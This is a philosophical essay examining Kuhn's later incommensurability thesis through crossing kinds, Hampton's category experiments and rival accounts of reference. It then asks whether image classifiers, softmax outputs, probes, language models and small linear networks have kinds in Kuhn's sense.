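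His other chemical examples work better. A strong electrolyte is a compound that breaks up completely into ions in solution. Some acids do this and others do not, and some bases do it too, so the categories "acid" and "strong electrolyte" overlap without either containing the other. Khalidi's *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* illustrates another case with a diagram of atoms classified by atomic number and by mass. The atomic number is the number of protons, and the mass number is the number of protons and neutrons combined. Carbon-14 shares its atomic number with carbon-12 and its mass number with nitrogen-14. Physicists need both classifications to describe the decay of carbon-14, in which a neutron turns into a proton, the mass number stays at 14, and the atom becomes nitrogen.

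In biology, McDonough's example is "carnivore" and "mammal". Wolves are both, cows are only mammals, and crocodiles are only carnivores. McDonough lists "carnivore" beside "herbivore" and "omnivore", so he is classifying animals by diet. The zoological order Carnivora is a different category, which lies entirely within the mammals and includes the bamboo-eating giant panda. Khalidi uses "parasite" and "insect". Fleas are both, tapeworms are only parasites, and flies are only insects.

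Hacking tried to defend the claim that kinds form a tree against his own counterexample, "poison", by requiring only "real kinds" to form one. He took the notion of a real kind from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that there is practically no end of things to discover about such a kind. Hacking thought that arsenic meets this standard and poison does not. Khalidi replies that "poison" is a legitimate scientific category, with a field, toxicology, built on it. McDonough makes three further objections. First, the restriction to real kinds does not remove the other counterexamples, because there is as much to learn about metals as about anything. Second, nobody knows whether the facts about acids or amphibians will run out, and if chemists did learn everything about strong electrolytes, they would still regard them as a scientific kind. Third, Hacking gives no reason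 for the restriction except that it removes an awkward example.

Psychology seemed to offer the tree some independent support. The philosopher Fred Sommers had argued that predicates form a hierarchy, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that even young children almost always respect it. Khalidi answers that their hierarchy concerns the things to which a word *could* sensibly apply. It makes sense to ask whether a ball, a fire engine or a snowball is red and whether it is round, so "red" and "round" fit Sommers's hierarchy. But the things that are actually red and the things that are actually round overlap, and neither group contains the other.

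Khalidi accepts that some individual systems, such as the Linnaean classification of living things, contain no crossing kinds, but he denies that this is what makes a category natural. In *Carving nature at the joints* (1993) he had already argued that scientific classification depends on our interests, so different schemes for the same things can coexist.

These examples refute the principle as Kuhn worded it in 1990, but not the narrower version limited to contrast sets. "Which family does bismuth belong to?" and "Is bismuth a metal?" are different questions, and the possible answers to each one still exclude one another. The narrower version is therefore worth keeping, but it allows categories from different contrast sets to overlap a great deal within a single science.

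### Chairs that are not furniture

Everyday words raise a different problem, because speakers may not treat inclusion as a relation between sets. If all lamps are furniture and a car headlamp is a lamp, then a car headlamp is furniture. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, tested whether people accept such conclusions.

In Hampton's first experiment, 20 students considered 16 objects for each of five narrower categories (beds, chairs, lamps, shelves and cases). They rated on a seven-point scale whether each object belonged to its narrower category, whether it was furniture, and whether the narrower category was itself a kind of furniture. In 1,279 cases, the student accepted that the narrower category was a kind of furniture. In 287 of these (22%), the student nevertheless said that the object belonged to the narrower category but was not furniture.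 The second experiment used 22 students, eight broad categories, 14 narrower ones and 121 objects. The same pattern appeared in 21% of cases, ranging from 2% for one group of tools to 44% for a group of kitchen utensils.

Hampton had picked the objects to make about a quarter of them produce the pattern, so these percentages do not measure how common it is in ordinary life. For most of the narrower categories, though, the students consistently contradicted the logic on the same objects, which means the pattern was not random error. At the end of the second experiment, after seeing all the awkward objects, they judged the general statements again, and they neither changed their minds nor became less confident.

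"Lamp" may have two senses, with headlamps being lamps in only one of them, but Hampton concluded that such ambiguity could explain no more than about half of the objects he tested. He used 44 objects for which between a quarter and three quarters of the answers showed the pattern. If ambiguity were the explanation, students who stuck to one sense should have denied both that the object was a lamp and that it was furniture. Students denied both in 230 answers but accepted both in another 232.

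His own explanation is that people take "a chair is a kind of furniture" to mean that chairs typically are furniture. He expected most of them to say no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture. He also cites a study of folk botany with a similar result, in which people called a scrub oak an oak and an oak a kind of tree, but did not call a scrub oak a tree.

Kuhn's no-overlap principle lets two kinds share members only if one is a species of the other. Speakers regard chairs as a species of furniture, so the principle should allow the two to overlap. But when the same speakers sort individual objects, the kinds cross: an armchair is both, a car seat may be only a chair, and a table is only furniture. The principle can therefore be applied either to what speakers say about their kinds or to how they sort things, and a vocabulary can satisfy one version while breaking the other. Kuhn can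 accept this for ordinary words, since he came to think that generalisations using them admit exceptions. But anyone who checks a system for crossing kinds needs to have it sort the items, because asking it which kinds include which may give a different answer.

### Why not simply add the foreign kind?

McDonough drops the ban on crossing within a taxonomy but keeps it between rival taxonomies. He also replaces Hacking's account of what makes a kind scientific. On his view, a kind is scientific if it helps guide research as part of a disciplinary matrix, Kuhn's term for the assumptions, values and methods that researchers in a field share. The kinds of chemistry then look more like a quilt of overlapping patches than a tree. Researchers who fully accept a matrix believe that its kinds are the best available description of their subject.

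He compares a change of matrix to learning a new card game. In Panguingue, a form of rummy, players can score with three cards of one suit in sequence, and the pack contains no eights. In Canasta, a related game, such sequences don't score and the pack includes eights. Someone who knows Panguingue well and takes up Canasta may collect worthless sequences, or throw away a six and a seven because they assume no eight will turn up. A complete beginner would not make these mistakes, but the experienced player already has most of the skills that Canasta requires.

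This is a plausible account of why scientists misunderstand one another, but it does not explain why they can't add a rival's kind to their own. Their taxonomy has room for another kind, and commitment to the best available description is no reason to refuse it, because adding it might improve the description.

Kuhn's point about conflicting expectations can partly fill the gap. Bismuth, which is both a metal and a member of column 5A, causes no problem because the expectations attached to the two categories are independent. Chemists expect a metal to conduct electricity and a member of column 5A to have five outer electrons. Expectations that allow exceptions, such as that adult insects have wings, also cause few problems.

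With "planet" the conflict is strict, since the two sides' expectations about Mars cannot both be right. But the crossing of their kinds does not produce this conflict, because they would still have disagreed about Mars if they had counted exactly the same bodies as planets. They could then have stated the disagreement in a single sentence, "planets travel around the Sun", which one side would have affirmed and the other denied. Because their kinds crossed, they first had to sort out whether the Sun, the Moon and the Earth were among the bodies they were discussing.

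A Ptolemaic astronomer can add the Copernican kind "planet" to his taxonomy as a list of bodies, but he can't also adopt the Copernicans' expectations about those bodies and keep his own. Kuhn's argument holds in this case if those expectations are part of the kind. If astronomers can learn which bodies Copernicans call planets and treat the rest as a theory that may be false, the obstacle is an ordinary disagreement about facts. The debate over reference is mainly about whether a kind can be separated from beliefs about it in this way.

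### Comparing theories through what they refer to

Sankey distinguishes two ways to compare theories. When two theories share a vocabulary, we can compare them point by point, because one may assert exactly the statement that the other denies. When their words differ in meaning, we can still compare them if the words refer to some or all of the same things. In a 2018 paper that McDowell quotes, Sankey concludes that rival theories can therefore agree or conflict even where translation fails.

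In Ptolemy's system, Venus stays between the Earth and the Sun, so observers on Earth should never see it almost fully lit. In Copernicus's system, Venus also passes behind the Sun, so they should sometimes see it that way. Through his telescope, Galileo saw Venus go through the full range of phases. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers could both understand this result without agreeing on what a planet is, because both could point to Venus.

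Sankey notes that Kuhn himself wrote in 1976 that comparing theories requires only that we identify what their terms refer to. McDowell goes further and argues that Kuhn accepted much of the causal theory of reference, although most readers think he had to reject it. Kuhn called the theory "a great advance" and praised it as a way of tracing the Moon, Mars and the other individual bodies through the Copernican revolution. He denied only that it could do the same for the kind "planet".

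According to McDowell, Kuhn thought that kind terms fit the causal theory to different degrees. "Gold" fits very well, because people in most cultures could recognise samples of it, and chemists hardly changed their minds about which samples were gold when they discovered its atomic number. "Electric charge" fits less well. Someone who has seen a charge deflect the needle of an instrument, and has learned the name for the cause, can't yet apply the name to a thunderstorm. Teachers have to point to several examples and contrast them with other causes, since gravity or a magnet can also move the needle. Kuhn called it "redubbing" when scientists attach an old word to the world in a new way, as he thought they did with "water" in the 1780s. If McDowell is right, critics who cite the causal theory against incommensurability also have to show, case by case, that no redubbing took place.

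In *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Kuukkanen (2010) thinks that Kuhn accepted the causal theory of reference for proper names but rejected it as a general account of scientific terms. On this reading, a network of similarities and differences determines what a kind term refers to, and the network may change in a revolution. McDowell objects that this reading attributes to Kuhn the view that descriptions fix reference, which Kuhn disclaimed.

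On both readings, individual things can keep their names while the kinds above them change, which is what matters for crossing kinds. Sankey is therefore right that crossing kinds do not prevent scientists from testing rival predictions about Mars or Venus. This is a weaker objection to Kuhn's later thesis than it seems, because the thesis is that the kinds cannot be translated, which leaves room for testing predictions. The appeal to reference also works best where both sides can pick out the objects without relying on either theory, as they can with Venus but not with phlogiston.

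### Comparing theories through features

Andersen (2006), in *How to recognize intruders in your niche*, thinks that the appeal to shared reference assumes what Kuhn denied. On the causal theory, samples belong to one kind because they share an internal structure that exists whether or not anyone has classified them. Kuhn did not believe that the world comes already divided into kinds. His defenders therefore need another way to explain how incommensurable theories can be rivals, because astrophysics and immunology also have different vocabularies and nobody has to choose between them.

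Her answer starts from the features people use to recognise kinds. People who recognise ducks by different features pick out the same birds only because those features go together in nature. A kind is thus a bundle of features, and the bundle amounts to a prediction that a bird with a duck's neck and beak will also have a duck's colour. An animal with features from two competing bundles, like the platypus, shows that the prediction was wrong and that people have to bundle the features differently.

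There may be several ways to group features into concepts, each consistent with everything observed so far. On Andersen's account, two theories compete when they share some features but group them differently, so that they classify the same object differently and make different predictions about it. Ptolemaic astronomers and Kepler's followers competed in this sense. Astrophysicists and health physicists do not, because although both use the concepts of nucleus and radiation, their other concepts concern separate matters, such as how stars produce heavy elements and how radiation affects tissue.

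Andersen sums this up in a second no-overlap principle, which says that two specialties can coexist peacefully only if any two bundles, one from each specialty, are either identical or share no features. The word "fruit" shows that this is too strict. Botanists use it for the part of a plant that develops from the flower and holds the seeds, while cooks use it for sweet, fleshy produce. The bundles share features, and the kinds overlap without either containing the other: apples are fruit for both, tomatoes only for botanists and rhubarb only for cooks. Yet botanists and cooks are not rivals, because they do not expect different things of a tomato. In Andersen's account, the requirement of different expectations identifies rivals, and shared features matter because they let both sides check which expectation is correct.

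### Is there any argument for the thesis?

Most critics argue that incommensurability does not exist or is harmless. Mizrahi, in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, finds no valid deductive argument for it and no good historical evidence.

Mizrahi considers a deductive argument that successive theories are incommensurable because terms such as "planet" and "mass" refer to different things in them. He objects that the conclusion does not follow. Zoologists use "kid" for a young goat and ordinary speakers use it for a child, but zoology and ordinary speech are compatible. He thinks incommensurability does not follow when scientists drop a term either. Followers of the phlogiston theory could not easily explain why some metals gain weight when they burn, but they could have added oxygen to their theory and said that a burning metal loses phlogiston and gains oxygen.

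For historical evidence, Mizrahi uses the discovery of how blood circulates. The ancient physician Galen believed that small connections, called anastomoses, joined the arteries and veins. In the seventeenth century William Harvey argued that blood circulates but could not find the connections. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi saw them through a microscope in the lungs of frogs. Galen's old concept thus completed Harvey's new theory. Mizrahi argues that a few episodes favoring Kuhn do not establish a general truth, though he does not claim that this one refutes Kuhn. If Kuhn's defenders claim only that *some* changes involve incommensurability, Mizrahi thinks the thesis explains and predicts nothing, and is no more informative than saying that some scientific discoveries turn out to be frauds.

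The best reply is that Kuhn's later argument starts from kinds that cross and carry conflicting expectations, not from change of reference alone. Two kinds cross when they share some members but neither contains the other. The two uses of "kid" do not cross, because no young goat is a human child. Mizrahi quotes the no-overlap principle but makes little use of it. He suggests that "puppy" and "dog" may break it, but every puppy is a dog, so these kinds do not cross either. "Puppy" and "poodle" would have been a better example, since they do.

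A referee told Mizrahi that incompatible concepts are evidence for change of reference, and not the reverse. He replied that this leaves no argument for the incompatibility. Crossing kinds with strict, conflicting expectations provide such an argument, at least for "planet". Phlogiston is also harder to combine with oxygen than he suggests. In the phlogiston theory, a metal is a compound of phlogiston and calx, the powder that remains after burning. Lavoisier instead classified the metal as an element and the calx as a compound. A chemist who adds oxygen to the older theory has still not accepted this classification.

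The same reply makes the historical thesis more useful than Mizrahi allows. The thesis is then that scientists can simply add a new kind unless it crosses one of theirs and brings conflicting expectations. The anastomoses fit this, because the tiny vessels that Malpighi found crossed no kind that Harvey needed to keep. Mizrahi's point about sampling still stands, because Kuhn relied on a few favourite cases, which cannot show how often scientific change takes this form.

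### Which conditions can be asked of any system

The objections affect the four conditions for a clash differently. We can ask whether kinds cross in any two systems that sort the same items, without requiring a language, a theory of reference or a belief about which kinds are real. But kinds commonly cross within chemistry, biology and everyday speech, so a crossing alone is weak evidence of anything.

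We can test whether a system treats its categories as exclusive, but only within one contrast set at a time. Even chemists would fail the test if it covered their whole vocabulary.

Conflicting expectations separate "planet" from "fruit", and without them neither McDonough's ban on crossing between rivals nor Andersen's rule about features picks out the right cases. The requirement that expectations conflict applies only to systems whose predictions about an item depend on the category they put it in. A filing clerk who puts red folders on one shelf and blue folders on another has exclusive categories, but need not expect anything about a folder because of its shelf.

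The remaining condition is that neither system can add the other's kind without rearranging its own. The tree no longer supports this condition, because real vocabularies are not trees. We can still ask whether a system can learn the new kind, along with the expectations attached to it, and go on using its old kinds as before. Kuhn's bilinguals can do so only by keeping the two vocabularies apart. The question applies only to a system that can learn new kinds, and comparing two finished classifications will not answer it.

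## Whether a network's categories are kinds in Kuhn's sense

Kuhn developed his account for communities of people who talk to one another. An image classifier belongs to no community and makes no statements, so someone could object that the four conditions do not apply to it. Kuhn's writings support both sides of this dispute.

### A taxonomy before language

In his 1990 address, Kuhn explained incommensurability in terms of words, then added that he might better have spoken of concepts. He suggested that a lexical taxonomy is really a conceptual scheme, by which he meant "a particular operating mode of a mental module prerequisite to having beliefs". This mode both supplies and limits the beliefs a creature can form. Kuhn thought that animals have some such module and that it came before language. He presumed that it evolved for the senses, most obviously for vision, and thought that it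 developed from a more basic mechanism that lets an organism recognise a thing as the same thing by following its path through space and time.

If animals have taxonomies, a system can have one without making statements. An image classifier might be a better candidate than a chemist's vocabulary, since it does the job for which Kuhn thought the module first evolved. But Kuhn made the suggestion about animals in a closing remark and gave no evidence for it there. He also said he would go on writing about words, because the knowledge he dealt with comes in verbal or symbolic form. And the suggestion fits badly with his first mark of a kind term, which is that it can take an indefinite article. A module without language would have to mark its kinds in some other way, and Kuhn did not say how.

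Members of a community need only share the structure of their lexicons, so we could treat retrained copies of a network as members of one community if the relations among their categories are the same, even though their weights differ. But Kuhn also thought conversation was essential to a community. The need to keep a conversation going holds the community together, and breakdowns in conversation split it. Copies of a network do not talk to each other, and they agree only because they learned from the same examples.

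### Kuhn's computer program

Kuhn also tried to model this kind of learning on a computer. Some readers of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) complained that he had made science depend on intuitions that nobody could analyse. In a postscript added in 1969, he answered that these intuitions belong to trained groups and that he was experimenting with a computer program to investigate them at an elementary level. He described the program in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974), where he discussed a child learning to tell ducks, geese and swans apart.

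The machine receives each stimulus as a string of *n* digits. It applies a different function to the digit in each position, and the *n* results determine a point in what Kuhn called a quality space. The closer two points are, the more similar the stimuli are for the machine, so different functions produce different patterns of similarity. A programmer can choose the functions, but the machine can also find them itself if the stimuli can form clusters and someone tells it which stimuli belong together and which apart. Kuhn noted that the child needs a teacher too, since the child did not discover for himself that there were swans, geese and ducks.

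This resembles how engineers train a classifier on labeled examples, with the quality space serving as the representation. The main difference is that Kuhn's machine transforms each digit separately, which limits what it can learn. Suppose the stimuli have two digits, and the teacher puts 00 and 11 in one kind and 01 and 10 in the other. Whatever functions the machine uses, the four stimuli lie at the corners of a rectangle, with 00 and 11 diagonally opposite. A diagonal is never shorter than a side, so in ordinary distance every stimulus is at least as close to both members of the other kind as to its own partner. A neural network can learn this grouping because its layers combine the digits.

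Kuhn said that the experiment was in its early stages, and the essay gives no results. It is therefore little evidence about machines, but it shows that he thought a machine could acquire the sort of groupings he had in mind. In the postscript he described scientific revolutions in the same terms. After a revolution, scientists put some objects that they used to group together into different sets. For example, when chemists moved the metals from the compounds to the elements, the change helped produce new theories of combustion and acidity. Two networks that group the same objects differently would fit much of this early description. The kind label and the no-overlap principle belong to Kuhn's later account, and they are harder to find in a network.

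The 1974 essay also contains an argument about boundaries that applies to classifiers. Suppose a philosopher replaces the child's sense of similarity with a line around each cluster of birds. If the lines are tight, the next swan may fall outside its line even though the child would recognise it at once. If the lines are wide enough to fill the whole space, every possible bird has a name, but the child loses the knowledge that no birds exist between swans and geese. Lines drawn in between work for a time, but the philosopher may have to move them whenever a new swan turns up. Kuhn concluded that the lines don't help the child unless the child meets a series of birds that fills the gap between the clusters.

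### What the cognitive readings add

Andersen, Barker and Chen (1996), in *Kuhn's mature philosophy of science and cognitive psychology*, argued that psychological experiments independently support Kuhn's theory of concepts. They relied largely on the work of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who showed that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. If a definition determined membership, all members should be equally good examples. Rosch also found that the Dani of New Guinea reliably picked out the best example of a colour even when their language had no name for it. This fits Kuhn's suggestion that some categories do not depend on words.

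Andersen and her co-authors represent a concept by a frame, an idea they took from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. A frame consists of attributes, such as a bird's neck length and body size, the values each attribute can take, and constraints on how the values combine. For wild waterfowl, a long neck requires a large body. Their frame for "celestial body" around 1700 has five attributes. Four have three possible values and one has two, which makes 162 combinations. Astronomers used only five categories: stars, planets, satellites, returning comets and non-returning comets.

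In this account, moving objects from one class to another may not be enough to make two taxonomies incommensurable. In astronomy, incommensurability arose from entirely new attributes, which describe a body's orbital path. Earlier astronomers had predicted only a planet's angular position, and Kepler was the first to give the path itself physical significance. If Andersen and colleagues are right, a comparison of two networks should also cover the features their categories depend on. Two networks could use the same features and still form crossing categories, or they could use different features and sort every picture the same way.

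In a note, the three philosophers draw on Churchland's comparison of learning in neural networks with human concepts. They say that training a network on labelled examples is very similar to concept learning as Kuhn described it. Training divides the network's space into regions, one for each concept, and the centre of each region represents the typical member. The network assigns a new item to the concept whose centre is closest, and fills in any features missing from the input with the typical member's values. This is a simple form of expectation. A network that receives only the front half of a duck and completes the picture with webbed feet has made a prediction about something it has not examined. An ordinary classifier produces only a label, so its expectations are harder to find.

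Bird (2012), in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, thinks work on cognitive habits is more promising than this work on concepts. Through practice with solved problems, scientists come to make certain inferences without conscious thought. An Aristotelian who sees something moving infers that something is causing the motion, while a Newtonian looks for a cause only when the motion changes. Training also affects how people sort things. Bird cites a study in which beginners grouped physics problems by the objects they mentioned, whereas experts grouped them by the principle needed to solve them.

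According to Bird, Thomas Nickles was the first to connect Kuhn's exemplars with case-based reasoning, in which a program stores solved cases and compares each new problem with them. Nickles found two differences between these programs and Kuhn's account. The programs usually also store cases in which a comparison failed, while Kuhn's exemplars are all successes, and Kuhn said too little about how exemplars change when scientists apply them to new problems. Bird adds that learning from examples is neither mysterious nor irrational, since neural networks trained this way recognise faces and speech and filter spam.

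Bird argues that since networks can learn from examples without explicit rules, scientists may do so as well. This doesn't show that every system that learns from examples has a taxonomy. A spam filter learns from examples, but "spam" and "not spam" may only be the two ends of a scale, with a cut-off that an engineer can move. To apply Kuhn's later account, we also need to know what makes a category a kind and what prevents kinds from partly overlapping.

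### What an image classifier lacks

Kuhn compared discussion to a game that people leave if they assert both a statement and its contrary. A classifier asserts nothing, so it is not a player in this game, but mismatched categories can still cause trouble for the people who use it. For example, if two hospitals rely on classifiers whose disease categories partly overlap, their doctors may misunderstand each other.

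A second difficulty is that designers choose the label set. Suppose one team trains a classifier to label Ptolemy's seven bodies "planet" and another trains one to give that label to the six bodies that Copernicus counted. The two categories will overlap without either containing the other, but only because the teams chose different labels. To study the networks themselves, researchers can give several of them the same label set and look for consistent differences in how the networks apply it. They can also look for learned categories that nobody labeled.

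It is hard to tell which of a network's learned categories carry the kind label. A probe might detect "duck", "striped" and "photographed at dusk" equally well. The no-overlap principle applies only to "duck", because the other two are features, and an animal can be both striped and photographed at dusk. English grammar marks the difference, since we can say "a duck" but not "a striped". In the network's representation, all three are patterns in a list of numbers, so a researcher who calls one a kind and another a feature has added the kind label herself.

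We could instead test how the network uses a category. If altering "duck" changes many of the network's predictions, such as those about feet, beak and surroundings, the category functions much as Kuhn thought kinds do. Altering "photographed at dusk" presumably changes predictions about light and colour and little else. But this is a difference of degree, whereas an English word either can take an indefinite article or cannot. The researcher would have to choose a cut-off between kinds and features, and the number of crossing kinds she finds would depend on that choice.

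### When the output formula forbids overlap

Whether a classifier treats its labels as exclusive depends mainly on how it turns scores into probabilities. The standard formula, softmax, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a picture receives scores of 2 for "duck", 1 for "goose" and 0 for "swan". The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. The probability of "duck" is 7.389/11.107, or 0.665, and the probabilities of "goose" and "swan" are 0.245 and 0.090.

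Now suppose another picture receives the same scores for "duck" and "swan" but a score of 4 for "goose". The exponential of 4 is 54.598, so the total rises to 62.987 and the probability of "duck" falls to 0.117. The second picture is as much like a duck as the first by the network's score, but its higher score for "goose" lowers the probability of "duck".

Designers who want to allow several labels for one picture can convert each score separately:

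*q*ₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*ₖ))

Each output is then the score for a separate yes-or-no question, and the scores need not add up to one. The table compares the two methods on the two pictures above and on a third, which gets low scores for all three birds.

| Scores for duck, goose and swan | Softmax | Independent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 |
| 2, 4, 0 | 0.117, 0.867, 0.016 | 0.881, 0.982, 0.500 |
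| −8, −9, −10 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | All below 0.001 |

A classifier with independent outputs rates the second picture as very probably a duck and also very probably a goose. A softmax classifier cannot do this, because its probabilities sum to one and so two of them cannot both exceed one half. It therefore meets the first of the four conditions automatically, even if its labels are "beach" and "sunset", which people readily apply to the same photograph.

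Softmax is also stricter than Kuhn's principle, which allows a species to share members with its genus. If the label set includes both "dog" and "poodle", the network has to divide probability between them when it classifies a picture of a poodle. Softmax therefore treats all the labels as one contrast set, whether or not they are real alternatives.

The third picture in the table might show a lorry. All its scores are exactly 10 lower than those of the first picture, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it gives the same probabilities and the classifier labels the lorry a duck. In Kuhn's terms, the classifier's categories fill the whole space and leave no gaps between them. It would assign a category even to a bird halfway between a swan and a goose, and its output gives no sign that such birds do not exist. The classifier excludes overlap between swans and geese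 because of the softmax formula, not because it has learned, as Kuhn's child has, that there is a gap between them.

Independent outputs can come closer to the child in this respect. If no training picture has both the "duck" and the "goose" label, training will lower the "goose" output for pictures of ducks, and the network may learn from these examples never to give both labels to an ordinary bird. But an unusual bird may still receive high scores for both. The network will then output both labels without revising its categories, whereas the platypus put naturalists under pressure to redesign their taxonomy.

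Categories in a representation resemble independent outputs. A typical probe for "duck" multiplies the numbers in the vector by a set of weights, adds the results, and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. A probe for "goose" does the same with different weights, and one vector can pass both tests. Even a very small network can hold two groupings that cross. The constraint that softmax places on a network's output therefore doesn't apply to its internal representations.

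### Is there always room for one more category?

This freedom suggests a general argument against applying Kuhn's account to networks. Kuhn's lexicons clash because one cannot accommodate a kind from the other, but a representation with many dimensions can accommodate almost any category. Suppose that 1,001 points in a space of 1,000 dimensions do not all lie on one flat surface of 999 dimensions. There are 2¹⁰⁰¹ ways to assign these points to two groups, and a flat boundary can separate the groups in every case. A researcher could thus add one probe for Ptolemy's planets and another for those of Copernicus without changing the network's weights or existing outputs.

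Even softmax can accommodate a new label. If we add "coot", with a score of 1, to the labels for the first picture in the table, the probability of "duck" falls from 0.665 to 0.534 and that of "goose" from 0.245 to 0.197. The probabilities of all the old labels fall by the same proportion, so "duck" remains about 2.7 times as probable as "goose".

The best reply is that Kuhn's ban concerns categories that people use for prediction. He never denied that speakers can understand a foreign kind and list its members, just as they can understand "grue". The result about 1,001 points illustrates the difference, because it holds even if a coin toss decides each point's group. A probe trained on such groups would sort all 1,001 points correctly but do no better than chance on a new one. Even a probe that does well on new items may pick out a distinction that the network never uses.

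Suppose a network does use two crossing categories for prediction, and one of its outputs estimates whether a bird will hiss. Being a *K* adds 2 to the score for hissing, and being an *L* subtracts 2. With independent outputs, the probability of hissing is 0.88 for a bird that is only a *K* and 0.12 for one that is only an *L*. A bird that is both has a score of 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. Kuhn's reason for the no-overlap principle was that speakers who used overlapping kinds would end up making incompatible predictions about the same object. A network that adds up evidence in this way makes only one prediction, which is uncertain but not contradictory.

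The reply therefore defends less of Kuhn's account than it seems to. It shows that reading a category from a representation is not the same as adding a kind, but it does not show that a single network cannot use crossing kinds. Conflict is more likely between two networks, where one may predict that a bird will hiss and the other that it won't. An engineer could combine them in one system with separate outputs for the two predictions and a signal that selects which to use. Such a system would be much like Kuhn's bilinguals. Experiments would have to determine whether an existing network can learn the second set of kinds without losing the first.

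### Language models and kind words

Some of these objections don't apply to language models. A language model produces sentences that contain kind words, and it generally uses the indefinite article as English speakers do, so its output has the grammatical mark of a kind. It also draws inferences with these words. For example, given a text about a poodle called Rex, it can say that Rex is a dog and not a cat.

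A language model also uses softmax, but to assign probabilities to possible next tokens. After "Rex is a", the tokens for "dog", "poodle" and "pet" compete for probability, although all three words may be true of Rex. These probabilities measure how likely each continuation is, so they do not show which kinds exclude one another. If a model treats "dog" and "cat" as exclusive, it has learned to do so from text, and researchers have to look for the exclusion in its inferences. Whether a language model meets the first of the four conditions is therefore an empirical question, whereas softmax settles it in advance for an image classifier.

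A language model learns its kinds from text written by people, without being given a list of them. That text comes from many communities and may include both cookery books and botany textbooks. A model might call a tomato a fruit in one context and a vegetable in another, in which case it would be using two lexicons separately, as a bilingual person does. It might also mix them within a single answer. Researchers therefore have to specify the context in which a model is using its kinds before comparing them with anyone else's.

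The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 against conceptual schemes in general, on the grounds that there is no neutral position from which to judge two schemes incommensurable, and that we can't recognise something as a language unless we can translate part of it. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses this argument against Fazi's view, in *The computational search for unity* (2024), that a language model builds a self-contained world. Denson replies that if the model's output is language, it is about the world we all share. For instance, when we say that a model has invented a fact, we assume that its sentence was about something we can check. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, answers that only the human reader judges the output to be wrong. She also thinks that Davidson misrepresented Kuhn, whose later version of incommensurability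 is local and does not prevent communication.

Fazi is right about the later Kuhn. Kuhn wrote in 1990 that two communities' lexicons must overlap in major ways, because otherwise nobody could learn one from the other. He could therefore accept that part of a language must be translatable and still hold that translation fails where kinds cross. But Kuhn's position gives little support to Fazi's view that humans and machines share no common experiential ground. A few crossing kinds within a largely shared vocabulary would be a much smaller difference. To find them, researchers need items that both the model and its users can sort.

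## Small networks that can be followed step by step

A large image classifier or language model has too many weights for anyone to trace how it came to group canaries with salmon. Networks that learn about a handful of items are easier to follow, and for the simplest we can derive the groupings from the training data by hand. These small networks show how learning from examples affects categories when the output formula doesn't prevent them from overlapping.

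### A network that learns about living things

From the late 1960s, many psychologists assumed that people store categories in a hierarchy and retrieve facts by moving through it. To decide whether a canary can move, for example, a person would go from "canary" to "bird" to "animal", where the answer is stored. *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) proposed instead that such knowledge lies in the strengths of connections between simple units, with no stored hierarchy.

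Geoffrey Hinton described the basic idea in 1981. If a network encodes canaries and robins by similar patterns of activity, what it learns about robins will carry over to canaries. Hinton had to design the patterns by hand. In the mid-1980s researchers began to use backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error, which allowed networks to learn useful patterns. David Rumelhart built a simplified version of Hinton's model, which Rogers and McClelland adopted.

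The network receives an input that identifies an animal or plant and has to produce that item's properties. At first it represents all the items in much the same way. As training proceeds, the animals separate from the plants, then the birds from the fish and the trees from the flowers, and finally the individual items from one another. The psychologist Frank Keil had seen a similar progression in children's concepts, and this match led McClelland to think that such networks could be the start of a psychological theory. The simulation shows that a tree of categories can form without being built in, but not why the broad groups come first.

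### Why the broad split comes first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) found the explanation by studying a simpler network. It has two sets of weights, **W**₁ and **W**₂, and its prediction for an input *x* is **W**₂**W**₁*x*. The network is linear because it leaves out the function that ordinary networks apply to the sums in each layer. A single set of weights could compute anything that these two can, but the second set changes how the network learns.

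Their example has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and five properties. The version here has seven properties, which gives rounder numbers. All four items grow. The two animals also move, and the two plants have roots. The canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The table shows how many properties each pair of items shares.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
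|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

We can describe the split between animals and plants by giving each animal the number 1 and each plant −1. If we multiply the canary's row by these numbers and add up the results, we get 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The salmon's row also gives 3, and the plants' rows give −3. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 3, so the pattern is an eigenvector of the table with eigenvalue 3. The pattern that gives every item a 1 has eigenvalue 7. The pattern with 1 for canary, −1 for salmon and 0 for both plants has eigenvalue 1, as does the one with 1 for oak, −1 for rose and 0 for both animals.

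The square root of an eigenvalue is a singular value of the table of items and properties. It measures how strongly the data support the pattern, and here the singular values are about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. Saxe and colleagues assumed that the weights start out small and random, that they change slowly, and that the inputs themselves do not make some items look more alike than others. Under these assumptions the network learns each pattern separately. If *s* is the singular value of a pattern and *a* is the strength with which the network has learned it so far, their solution amounts to the equation

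*τ* d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where *τ* is a constant that sets the speed of learning. The strength stops changing when *a* reaches *s*. The factor *a* is there because each set of weights can improve only as far as the other already passes the pattern on. Learning therefore starts very slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and it speeds up sooner for patterns with a larger *s*.

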